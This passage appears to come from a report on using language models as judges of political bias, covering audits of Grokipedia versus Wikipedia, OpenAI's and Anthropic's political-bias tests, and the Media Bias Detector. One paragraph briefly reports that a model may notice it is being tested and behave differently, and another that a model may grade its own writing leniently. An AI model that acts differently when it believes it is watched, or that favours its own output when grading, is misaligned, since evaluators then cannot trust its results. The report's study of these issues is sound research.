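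The evidence for that kind of asymmetry is mixed. In the Spanish study, Feijóo's name reduced support overall as much as Sánchez's did, and left-wing personas penalized Feijóo about as much as right-wing personas penalized Sánchez. Only Abascal's name drew an extra penalty, and even right-wing personas were slightly harsher on him than on Feijóo. This could reflect the model's lean, or its associations with one unusually controversial politician. Yeste and colleagues also cite a much larger audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, which varied only the name across 1.9 billion data points and found that models penalized right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones.

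A researcher could test whether such a penalty is related to political lean by giving the same names and texts to several models whose survey answers differ, then checking whether the models furthest to the left penalize right-wing speakers most. If all the models penalized them equally, shared associations from the training data would be the more likely cause.

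## Several models judging the same material

If a model's political lean affects its verdicts, models with different leans should disagree about the same text in a predictable direction. For example, a left-leaning model should rate a balanced biography of a conservative minister as slightly too favourable, and a right-leaning model should rate it as slightly too harsh. The errors should reverse for a balanced biography of a socialist minister.

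Comparing two models' ratings of texts about politicians from opposing sides helps distinguish political lean from strictness. For example, two models might rate biographies of a conservative minister and a socialist minister from −2 (strongly biased against the minister) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). If one model rates the conservative's biography 0.4 points higher than the other does, and the socialist's 0.4 points lower, politics is a likely explanation. If it rates both 0.4 points higher, it is probably more inclined to label any text as favourable.

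Even if this pattern didn't appear, the models' political lean could still affect their verdicts. Most of them lean the same way, so the differences between them may be too small to notice. A model's stated positions may also be a poor guide to its verdicts, as they were to its referendum votes in Barmettler's study. Some evidence suggests that models disagree more about certain targets than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) cites audits in which models gave different hate-speech labels to identical content, mostly where the content concerned particular social identities. If the models differed only in overall strictness, their disagreements would probably be spread more evenly across targets. However, these targets were social groups rather than parties, so the audits don't directly show a partisan lean.

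### Four judges on Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The company launched it in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia". In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries, all of whom served in government between 2016 and 2023. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

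The prompt defined a neutral text as one that presents all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, avoids taking sides, and uses factual language that doesn't try to persuade. The text should also separate facts from opinions, keep an even tone, and avoid exaggerating fringe views, stating seriously contested claims as facts, or using judgemental language. The researchers adapted this definition from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Each judge rated each article once, from −2 to +2, and briefly explained its choice.

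In the table, "average bias" is the average distance of a judge's ratings from zero, in either direction.

| Judge | Average bias, Grokipedia | Average bias, Wikipedia | Gap | Rated neutral, Grokipedia | Rated neutral, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.946 | 0.707 | 0.239 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Mistral | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.093 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.076 | 84.2% | 89.7% |
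| Grok | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.041 | 65.6% | 70.0% |

All four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which had written it. But they disagreed widely about how common bias was. Across both encyclopedias, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Someone using just one of these models would therefore conclude that both encyclopedias are mostly neutral or mostly biased, depending on the model. The audit can't show which model is closer to the truth, because no people rated the articles.

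The gaps also partly reflect strictness, because a judge that rarely scores above zero can't produce a large gap. In relative terms, DeepSeek's average bias score was 60% higher for Grokipedia than for Wikipedia, compared with 48% for Mistral, 34% for Claude and 11% for Grok. Grok's gap was therefore the smallest in both absolute and relative terms. Grok may have scored its own writing leniently, or its politics may be closer to Grokipedia's. Scores from a single judge that also wrote the material can't distinguish between these explanations.

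All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.403, well below the usual minimum of 0.67. Claude and Grok agreed most, with a weighted kappa of 0.621, and Claude and DeepSeek agreed least, at 0.363. Strictness explains this pattern better than political lean does, because Claude was the strictest of the four and DeepSeek the most lenient. Lean might be expected to put Claude closer to DeepSeek than to Grok, since Claude and DeepSeek both usually test as left-leaning while the evidence on Grok is mixed.

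### What the regressions test

To find out which politicians each encyclopedia favoured, Vlahos and colleagues used a dataset in which experts had scored political parties on economic policy, immigration, LGBT equality, populism and other subjects. They gave each politician the party's scores on nine such scales. This kept the models' own politics out of the labels. For each encyclopedia $s$, they then fitted

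$$Y_{ims} = \alpha_s + \boldsymbol{\beta}_s \cdot \mathbf{x}_i + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{ims}$$

where $Y_{ims}$ is judge $m$'s rating of the article on politician $i$, $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds the nine scores, $\gamma_{ms}$ is the judge's overall shift compared with Mistral, and $\varepsilon_{ims}$ is the part left unexplained. Each number in $\boldsymbol{\beta}_s$ is the change in the rating when one score rises by a standard deviation.

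Grokipedia's ratings rose by 0.221 for each step to the economic right and fell by 0.095 for each step toward support for LGBT equality. On Wikipedia, economic position made almost no difference (−0.005), while support for LGBT equality raised the rating by 0.077. Claude's ratings were 0.472 higher than Mistral's on Grokipedia and 0.346 higher on Wikipedia. The shifts for Grok and DeepSeek were all smaller than 0.05.

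This equation can't show whether the judges' leans mattered, because it uses the same $\boldsymbol{\beta}_s$ for all four. It allows a judge to be more generous to everyone, but not only to one side. To test for lean, a researcher could add a term $\boldsymbol{\delta}_{ms} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$, which lets the effect of ideology differ between judges, and check whether the judges furthest left rated articles on right-wing politicians as more favourable than the other judges did. The audit already produced the ratings needed for this test.

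Another regression in the audit protects better against a lean that all the judges share. It subtracts each judge's rating of a politician's Grokipedia article from its rating of the same politician's Wikipedia article. If a judge is always half a point too harsh on articles about a particular person, the error cancels out. The economic result still held, and each step to the right moved the difference by 0.226 points, with Grokipedia the more favourable. This is good evidence that the encyclopedias treat right-wing politicians differently.

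It is weaker evidence about which encyclopedia is closer to neutral, because that depends on where the judges place zero. Suppose two articles on a right-wing politician are equally biased, with Wikipedia's slightly too critical, at −0.5, and Grokipedia's slightly too favourable, at +0.5. If every judge's neutral point is half a point too far left, the judges will rate Wikipedia 0 and Grokipedia +1, and Wikipedia will look neutral. The same would happen if Wikipedia treated a left-wing politician slightly too kindly and Grokipedia slightly too harshly.

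The judges rated Wikipedia as favouring politicians who support LGBT equality. Judges with a strong socially liberal lean would probably have rated that coverage as neutral, so the result is evidence against a strong shared lean on this subject. The effect of 0.077 is too small to rule out a mild lean.

The prompt used Wikipedia's definition of neutrality, which could also have given Wikipedia an advantage. Vlahos and colleagues therefore removed the definition and had the judges rate 100 pairs of articles again. About 86% of the labels stayed the same and 94% kept the same direction, so the exact wording doesn't seem to have decided the result. But much of the models' training data about encyclopedias probably came from Wikipedia, and removing the definition wouldn't change that.

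### Three control texts in PoliticsBench

Khetan and Khetan also chose judges with different political leans. In their early experiments, GPT-4.1 mini was furthest left, Grok 4.1 was furthest right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in between. The judges agreed closely across the benchmark, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, so these leans can't have made their scores differ much. But the judges were scoring how strongly a text expressed values such as egalitarianism and tradition, which is closer to recognizing a political view than to deciding what is fair.

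In the calibration test, a left-leaning text scored +50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one +15.5. These scores don't show where the judges' midpoint is, because each combines the text's actual lean with any error in the midpoint. The text labelled balanced would score +15.5 if it leaned left by 15.5 points and the midpoint were correct, or if it were perfectly balanced and the midpoint were off by 15.5 points. The judges' close agreement makes the combined score more certain but doesn't show how much of it comes from each cause.

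The scores for the other two texts, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, suggest an error in the opposite direction. If the two texts were equally extreme, their scores should average zero, but they average −6.1, which would suggest that the judges placed texts slightly too far right. The right-leaning text may also have been more strongly worded. With only one text of each kind, the apparent direction of the error depends on which texts one assumes are well matched.

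The scoring formula could also have produced the offset. The judges score ten traits from 0 to 20. The formula subtracts 10 from each score, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the results. "Nuanced pragmatism", which means balancing competing values, has a weight of +0.875 and so counts as left-wing. "Moral certainty" has a weight of −1 and counts as right-wing. Suppose a careful, balanced text scores 18 for nuanced pragmatism, 6 for moral certainty and 10 for everything else. Its total is

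$$0.875 \times (18 - 10) - 1 \times (6 - 10) = 7 + 4 = 11$$

The text would get most of the +15.5 just for being balanced.

It would help to use dozens of control texts on different subjects, each of which readers from both parties had approved as balanced. The texts' individual leans should roughly cancel out, so any remaining offset would come from the judges or the formula. The researchers could then have the judges place the same texts directly on a left–right scale. If the offset disappeared, the formula would be the likely cause.

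### Hidden country names in Poli-Bias

*Poli-Bias* used a second judge to check the first. The study gave seven models legal scenarios in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and target. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unequally they treated the countries. GLM-4.7, a model from another developer, scored the same pairs, and its averages for real countries in conflict or political tension were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher. But the two judges ranked the seven models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, and their scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons.

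Two people also scored 50 of the pairs without seeing the judges' scores. On average, their scores fell between Claude's and GLM's. On the randomly chosen half of the sample, the weighted kappa was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between Claude and the people. The judges were therefore fairly reliable for comparing models, but neither judge's scores could be trusted as an absolute measure of bias.

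The researchers then hid the countries' identities from the judges by replacing their names with "Country X" and "Country Y" and removing clues such as capitals and leaders. When they replaced only the names, GLM could still identify both countries in 45% of the pairs about active conflicts. Also removing the clues reduced this to 10%.

Hiding the countries' names lowered Claude's scores by an average of 0.25 points for real countries in conflict or tension and 0.05 for fictional ones, so knowing the real countries added about 0.2 points on a 15-point scale. These scores measure how unequally the answers treated the two countries, not which one they favoured. Masking had a larger effect on Claude's judgment of which country was favoured. Among pairs involving Israel in which Claude judged that the answers favoured one side, it named Israel as that side in 78% with names visible and 50% with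 names hidden. For the United States the share fell from 79% to 54%, and for Ukraine only from 82% to 72%.

These shares come from small samples, and *Poli-Bias* allows for two explanations. Claude may have expected the answers to favour certain countries, or the masking may have removed information it needed to recognize real favouritism. The second judge, GLM, can't help decide between these explanations, because the study used only Claude's judgments of which country an answer favoured. GLM's judgments on that question had matched the human annotators' less often (79% of the time, against 96% for Claude's). The agreement between the two judges therefore covers only the amount of bias, and a test for political skew would need agreement on its direction.

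### Typing errors that look like bias

Judges can also share an error that has nothing to do with politics. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how spelling mistakes affect judgments of social stereotypes. They used 3,822 model-written answers to questions such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina, when only one was said to be exhausted by noon. Each judge decided whether an answer supported one person, the other or neither. They then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and compared each judge's new verdicts with its verdicts on the clean text.

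| Judge | Neutral verdicts that became biased | Biased verdicts that became neutral | Share of neutral verdicts that became biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.6% |

In the first three models, typing errors were significantly more likely to create an apparent bias than to hide one. GPT-5.4's changes were split almost evenly between the two. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand a whole answer to see that it supports neither person, but can choose a person from one readable fragment. They didn't have people check that the altered answers kept their meaning, although the typing errors affected only spelling.

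The study didn't test political texts, but the error could easily look like political skew. If one party's supporters posted from their phones and made more typing errors, a judge like Llama could rate more of their neutral posts as biased. Qwen would make the same kind of mistake, so a researcher who used it to check Llama might take their agreement as confirmation. Measuring a judge's lean on policy questions would not help the researcher detect this problem.

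### What agreement between judges proves

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

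$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. Unanimous verdicts matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Newer models from competing companies can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time on a general test, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On pairs that tested safety, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right less often (68%) than the average single judge (71%).

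These tests weren't political, so political lean probably doesn't explain the shared errors. Nobody can calculate the same figure for the Grokipedia audit, because the formula needs correct answers. But if the errors of its four judges had a correlation of 0.5, the four would provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies, or with different survey answers, doesn't guarantee independent evidence. This also applies when a company such as Anthropic checks one grader against another.

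Judges may agree because they apply the same sound standard or because they share a political lean. Either would produce agreement, so finding more of it can't show which explanation is right, but evidence about the texts or the pattern of verdicts can. A sound standard better explains the agreement that Grokipedia treats right-wing politicians more favourably than Wikipedia does, because comparing the two encyclopedias cancels any constant error about a politician. A shared lean remains a serious possibility for claims that depend on where the judges place the neutral midpoint, such as the claim that Wikipedia is the more neutral encyclopedia.

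The swap standard tests for a shared lean more directly. If a panel of models rates both sides of many mirrored pairs alike, its agreement is much less likely to come from a shared lean. People from both parties would still have to approve the pairs, because if the models chose them, a shared lean could affect which texts they treated as mirror images.

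## Political raters in use at AI companies, news organisations and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic both use language models to grade how neutrally their chatbots handle politics, and both publish the scores. OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 to grade ChatGPT, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, so each grader was also one of the models being tested. Academic researchers use GPT-4o to rate the political lean of news articles for the public. Most people who see such scores can't check them, so it matters who can challenge the raters and what errors have already been found.

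### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and from cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five prompts: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. In the charged liberal prompt about the border, the user asks why the country pays for racist militarization while children die seeking asylum. In the charged conservative one, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military. OpenAI wanted open questions because it considered quizzes like the Political Compass Test too far from everyday use.

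The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer for five kinds of bias and then gave it an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The table's last column gives a judgment that each definition seems to leave to the grader.

| Kind of bias | What the grader penalizes | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, for example with scare quotes | Whether the answer does more than correct a fact |
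| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's stance | Whether the answer goes beyond matching the user's tone |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Whether a statement is opinion or fact |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one view or leaving others out | Which other views are legitimate |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Which reasons are valid |

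The grader's politics can probably affect ratings of asymmetric coverage the most. If a user asks what happens when the minimum wage rises, ChatGPT might reply that employment hardly changes, without mentioning any other view. A grader that treats the question as settled by research will rate the reply as correct, while one that treats it as still disputed among economists will rate it as one-sided. Most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested made more errors in favour of government intervention than in favour of free markets, so a grader's judgments on such questions may not be neutral.

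OpenAI checked the grader with reference answers it had written to illustrate its standard of objectivity. It had also used these answers to develop the grading instructions, so they were not an independent test. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with people. Even the reference answers did not score zero, which OpenAI attributes to its strict rubric. The answers may also have been slightly biased, or the grader may sometimes have penalized answers with nothing wrong in them.

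On a bias scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for an older model, o3, and 0.107 for GPT-4o. It says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%, which would be a drop of only 0.03 to 0.04 from those scores. When the models did show bias, they mostly gave personal opinions, covered one side more than the other, or escalated the user's language. They rarely refused to answer.

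Charged liberal prompts moved the answers further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. This is some evidence that the grader can detect left-leaning bias, because a grader that couldn't would have rated answers that went along with left-wing users as close to neutral. But the size of the difference is uncertain, because the liberal prompts may have been more provocative or the grader may have missed some of the left-leaning bias.

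OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes answers on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. The estimate doesn't directly contradict the Washington Post's results for GPT-5.5, because every question in the Post's test was political.

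Outsiders have limited means of challenging these results. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions about ChatGPT with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. But the post about the test gives only a few sample prompts and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. The Decoder points out that OpenAI based the test on its own definitions and developed it mainly for American English. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions.

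### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test that is closer to the swap standard. It has 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same topic from opposite sides. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

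Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria. The main one was even-handedness, meaning whether the model helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The other two criteria were whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to help.

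Without the requirement to help, a chatbot could meet the swap standard by refusing every political request, because it would treat both sides alike.

Anthropic tested six models. The table shows which of them received a system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before a conversation starts.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
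| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

The grader did not rank its own company's models first, so it doesn't seem to have favoured them much. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair, because Anthropic's system prompt tells Claude to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without one and with little reasoning. Anthropic has found that such prompts can appreciably change the results, so some or all of the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could come from the difference in setup.

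The scores also don't show which side got the better answers. If 94% means that 94% of the pairs passed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 80 pairs. Its score would be the same whether it helped the left more in all 80 or helped each side more in 40. To find out whether Claude leans left, researchers would have to sort the failed pairs by which side got the better answer.

Anthropic published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so anyone who can pay for the models can repeat the test or change the parts they object to. The company first reported that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 28% of its answers, then corrected the figure to 35% eleven days later without explaining the error. The correction moved Sonnet 4.5 from below Llama 4 (31%) and Grok 4 (34%) to above both, which suggests that small differences in this ranking don't mean much.

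Anthropic also acknowledges that the test mostly covers American politics, gives every topic equal weight however much the public cares about it, and evaluates only single replies. It adds that results can vary between runs by more than the reported margins of error.

### Why GPT-5 and Claude disagreed about Llama 4

To check that the results didn't depend on using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness matched Opus 4.1's on about 94% of the pairs and GPT-5's on about 92%. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85%, and Anthropic concludes from this that models are more consistent than people.

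These are raw percentages, and high agreement is easy to reach when most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of them, so an agreement of 92% corresponds to a kappa of roughly

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

The true figure could differ, because GPT-5 may have passed more or fewer pairs than Claude. But 0.56 would mean that the two graders often disagreed about the pairs that at least one of them failed, which matter most in checking for bias.

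The graders' overall scores for the models also correlated well. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's scores was 0.86, though this is a rough estimate because it is based on only six models.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* gives more detail on the GPT-5 check, which used 250 prompts. Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4, and Anthropic's staff read the answers to find out why. In some pairs, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but only said that the issue was complex and people had different views, without doing what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes rated these pairs as even-handed when Claude did not. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was noticeably clearer or more persuasive.

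Anthropic took Claude's grades from the probabilities Claude gave to possible next tokens. Those probabilities weren't available for GPT-5, which had to write out its grades instead, so Anthropic couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both models.

Claude and GPT-5 seem to have disagreed about what "even-handed" means, and the disagreement had no obvious connection to left or right. Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers were equally substantial and well presented. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on how one grader interpreted its instructions. A user who only wanted both sides to get a polite and relevant reply might prefer GPT-5's interpretation.

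Claude's interpretation can catch subtler favouritism, such as a brilliant essay for one side and a dull one for the other. But it relies more on the grader's judgment of which arguments are persuasive, and a political lean could influence that judgment.

### Whether a grader would miss a lean it shares

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both leaned left in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, so their agreement in Anthropic's cross-check doesn't rule out that both missed the same political bias.

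OpenAI's test is more exposed to this problem than Anthropic's. OpenAI's grader judges each answer by itself, so it needs its own standard of balance. If ChatGPT gives four arguments for stricter gun laws and two against, a grader with the same lean might rate that as a fair summary of the debate. Anthropic's grader compares the answers to two opposite requests and judges whether both sides got equally good help. This doesn't require it to locate the political centre, so an error in where it places the centre should mostly cancel out.

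Some errors would remain even in the paired test. A model might write a weak essay against gun control because it knows only the weaker arguments for that position. A grader with the same gap could conclude that the essay made the strongest case possible. A reader who opposes gun control would probably notice the missing arguments.

One way to test this comes from Anthropic's goal for Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. Only people on that side can say whether Claude has done so. In the published evaluation, a model judges in their place whether both sides got equal treatment.

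There is some evidence that people notice slant that the graders miss. In a later round of the reader study that Harrison describes, people rated Grok the most left-leaning model, while Anthropic's grader gave Grok 4 one of its highest scores. However, the tasks differed, and the versions of Grok may have differed too. A model can help a conservative write a good essay and still give a left-leaning answer to a neutral question, so the grader and the readers could both be right.

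OpenAI's finding about charged liberal prompts is evidence against a complete blind spot. A partial one remains possible, and neither company's published checks could detect it. A company could test for this by asking Republicans and Democrats to grade the same few hundred answers, then comparing the model's grades with each group's separately.

### Later results for Claude

Anthropic now repeats the paired test when it releases new models and reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports that the model scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 did and refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three. A Claude model again did the grading.

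The scores are hard to compare over time. Anthropic changed how the grader handles answers in unusual formats, which slightly altered the results for older models, and it left out Claude Fable 5 because it hadn't run that model through the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its safety scores, because the company's graders, data and policies change between releases. A one-point improvement from one system card to the next could come from a change in the grading.

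The results are also for Claude with Anthropic's public system prompt. Developers who build on Claude don't have to use this prompt, although Anthropic encourages them to adopt its wording on even-handedness. A newspaper that used Claude to rate articles for bias could therefore be running the model without instructions that may have improved its published score, and on a task the test doesn't include.

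Another test in the same system card, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is closer to a rating task. It measures whether a model relies on social stereotypes when answering questions about short passages. When the passage contained the answer, Sonnet 5 was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the drop came from Sonnet 5 replying that the answer could not be determined. It gave this reply slightly more often when the correct answer went against a stereotype than when it fitted one.

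That difference was small, but it shows that cautious answers can be uneven. A political rater that called too many articles "neutral" might do so more often for one side's, as GPT-3.5 did when it called left-leaning articles centrist. Checking only the articles it called biased would miss the problem.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use because they can sometimes detect that they are being tested. According to the system card, Sonnet 5 mentions that it may be in a test much more often than earlier models did, though Anthropic has found only modest effects on its behaviour. Each prompt in the political test looks like an ordinary request, so this test may be harder to recognize than most.

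The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that most of that model's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. The complaint isn't specifically about politics. But Anthropic learned why its graders disagreed about Llama 4 only because people read the answers, so less human review would probably leave more such disagreements unexplained.

### The Media Bias Detector

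Among political raters, the public can most directly use those that judge the news. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that tracks ten American and British publishers, including Breitbart, Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. The site collects each publisher's top 20 articles at regular intervals. GPT-4o then labels each article by topic, tone, and political lean on a five-point scale from "Democrat" to "Republican". Users can compare publishers on a topic such as immigration and follow changes since January 2024.

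The website distinguishes selection bias, which concerns the subjects a publisher covers, from framing bias, which concerns how it covers them. The political lean label, which is supposed to measure framing, rates how far an article aligns with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of one party.

In practice, GPT-4o confuses an article's subject with its political lean. When Wang and colleagues asked it to explain its labels, it associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever an article argued. Suppose two newspapers each publish 100 perfectly balanced articles. The first has 30 on crime and 10 on climate change, and the second has the reverse. If GPT-4o labels every crime article Republican and every climate article Democratic, the first paper will appear to lean Republican and the second Democratic, although they differ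 only in their choice of subjects.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and that GPT models tend to lean left. They argue that differences between publishers are still informative, especially when the articles cover the same event. This defence is reasonable, because an association between crime and Republicans should affect every publisher's crime articles similarly and largely cancel out in the comparison.

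The defence doesn't work for comparisons between topics. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user might discover, for example, that the *Wall Street Journal* is fairly neutral overall but leans Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights. GPT-4o's associations would produce the same pattern even if the newspaper covered all three subjects neutrally. A user can't easily tell whether the pattern comes from the newspaper or the model.

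People check the labels every week, but they see GPT-4o's output first and judge whether it is sound, instead of labelling the articles independently. Wang and colleagues chose this method because reasonable people often disagree about an article's lean. It should catch absurd labels but is less likely to catch a small, steady tilt, because someone who sees the label "leaning Republican" on a report about border crime may accept it even if they would have chosen "neutral" themselves. GPT-4o matched independent labels in the television study by Dutta and colleagues, but mildly slanted articles are probably harder to label than the strongly partisan segments common in that sample.

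The labels can change people's minds. Wang and colleagues surveyed 150 news consumers, split almost evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, about the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of the economy. At first, a quarter didn't know the paper well enough to answer, and the rest were about equally divided over whether the coverage was pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. After using the website, which labels most of that coverage neutral, 101 of the 150 called it neutral.

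Wang and colleagues describe this as the correct answer, although they say elsewhere that media bias generally has no known true value. The survey also asked whether Fox News or the *New York Times* had published more articles about Joe Biden's age, and the share who correctly answered Fox News rose from 71% to 85%. Anyone can check that answer by counting articles, but respondents who changed their minds about the *Wall Street Journal* were relying on GPT-4o's judgment.

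About half of the respondents said they mostly trusted the labels, and another third trusted them somewhat. Learning that an AI had produced the labels made no difference to their trust on average. Trust rose when respondents learned that people had validated the labels, even though this kind of validation could easily miss a political lean that those people shared with the AI. The 13 media experts the researchers interviewed were more sceptical and wanted to see more of the methods.

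Wang and colleagues publish their prompts and methods, so critics can examine how the labels are produced. But at the time of the study, ordinary users couldn't open individual articles from the part of the website that shows political lean, so they couldn't easily dispute a particular label. Some respondents asked for independent audits or wanted to know the politics of the website's team. An audit would be more useful, because a politically mixed team could still rely on a model that associates crime with Republicans.

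### Neutrality as a condition for government use

Governments can make a model's political ratings matter to the company that makes it. An American executive order of July 2025 aims to keep the government from using "woke" AI systems. Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's test in the context of the Trump administration's growing campaign against "woke AI".

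A company could offer its own test as evidence of neutrality, but the test would use that company's definition of neutrality and often its own grader. For example, OpenAI penalizes a chatbot for expressing personal political opinions, while Anthropic's main score compares the help each side receives. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

If an agency chose a single test for all companies, the choice of grader and passing score could decide which ones qualified. If it had required 90% on Anthropic's test in November 2025, GPT-5 would have failed by one point. A competitor's model would have graded it, and it would have been tested without a system prompt that might have raised its score. Llama 4's result would have depended heavily on whether Claude or GPT-5 was the grader. A company that failed would have good grounds to demand the individual verdicts and a review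 by people from both parties.

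## Attempts to remove political skew from ratings

A fair test of a remedy for political skew has to report both how far the gap between the sides narrowed and how well the rater still does its job, because a rater that labels every article "centre" treats both sides alike but is useless. The test also has to name a standard of neutrality, because a change that brings a rater closer to one standard can take it further from another.

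### Asking for neutrality

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label news articles, they told it, "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes." They also tried longer label definitions, labelled sample headlines, and further training.

The table shows results on the dataset of matched articles. The researchers used two indexes of mistakes. BTI-1 covers left and right articles the model called centre, and BTI-2 covers centre articles it called left or right. On both, a positive value suggests a left lean. The F1 score measures how well the model separated left and right articles from centre ones.

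| Remedy | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Left and right articles given either label | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.01 | 15.4% | 26.2% |
| Request to be unbiased | 0.01 | 0.00 | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| Longer definitions | 0.03 | 0.00 | 9.4% | 17.0% |
| Six sample headlines | 0.04 | 0.00 | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Training on an equal mix of articles | 0.00 | −0.68 | 89.9% | 77.8% |
| Training on left articles only | 0.00 | −1.00 | 100.0% | 80.0% |

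Asking GPT-3.5 to be unbiased nearly eliminated the gap in BTI-1, but it also made the model less accurate by the standard of the human labels. Of every 1,000 articles that leaned left or right, the model labeled 67 as left or right, down from 154. Some of the improvement in the gap follows automatically, because a model that rarely uses those labels has less room to treat the sides differently. If the gap had shrunk only in proportion to the labels, it would have fallen to about 0.03, so the request may have had some further effect.

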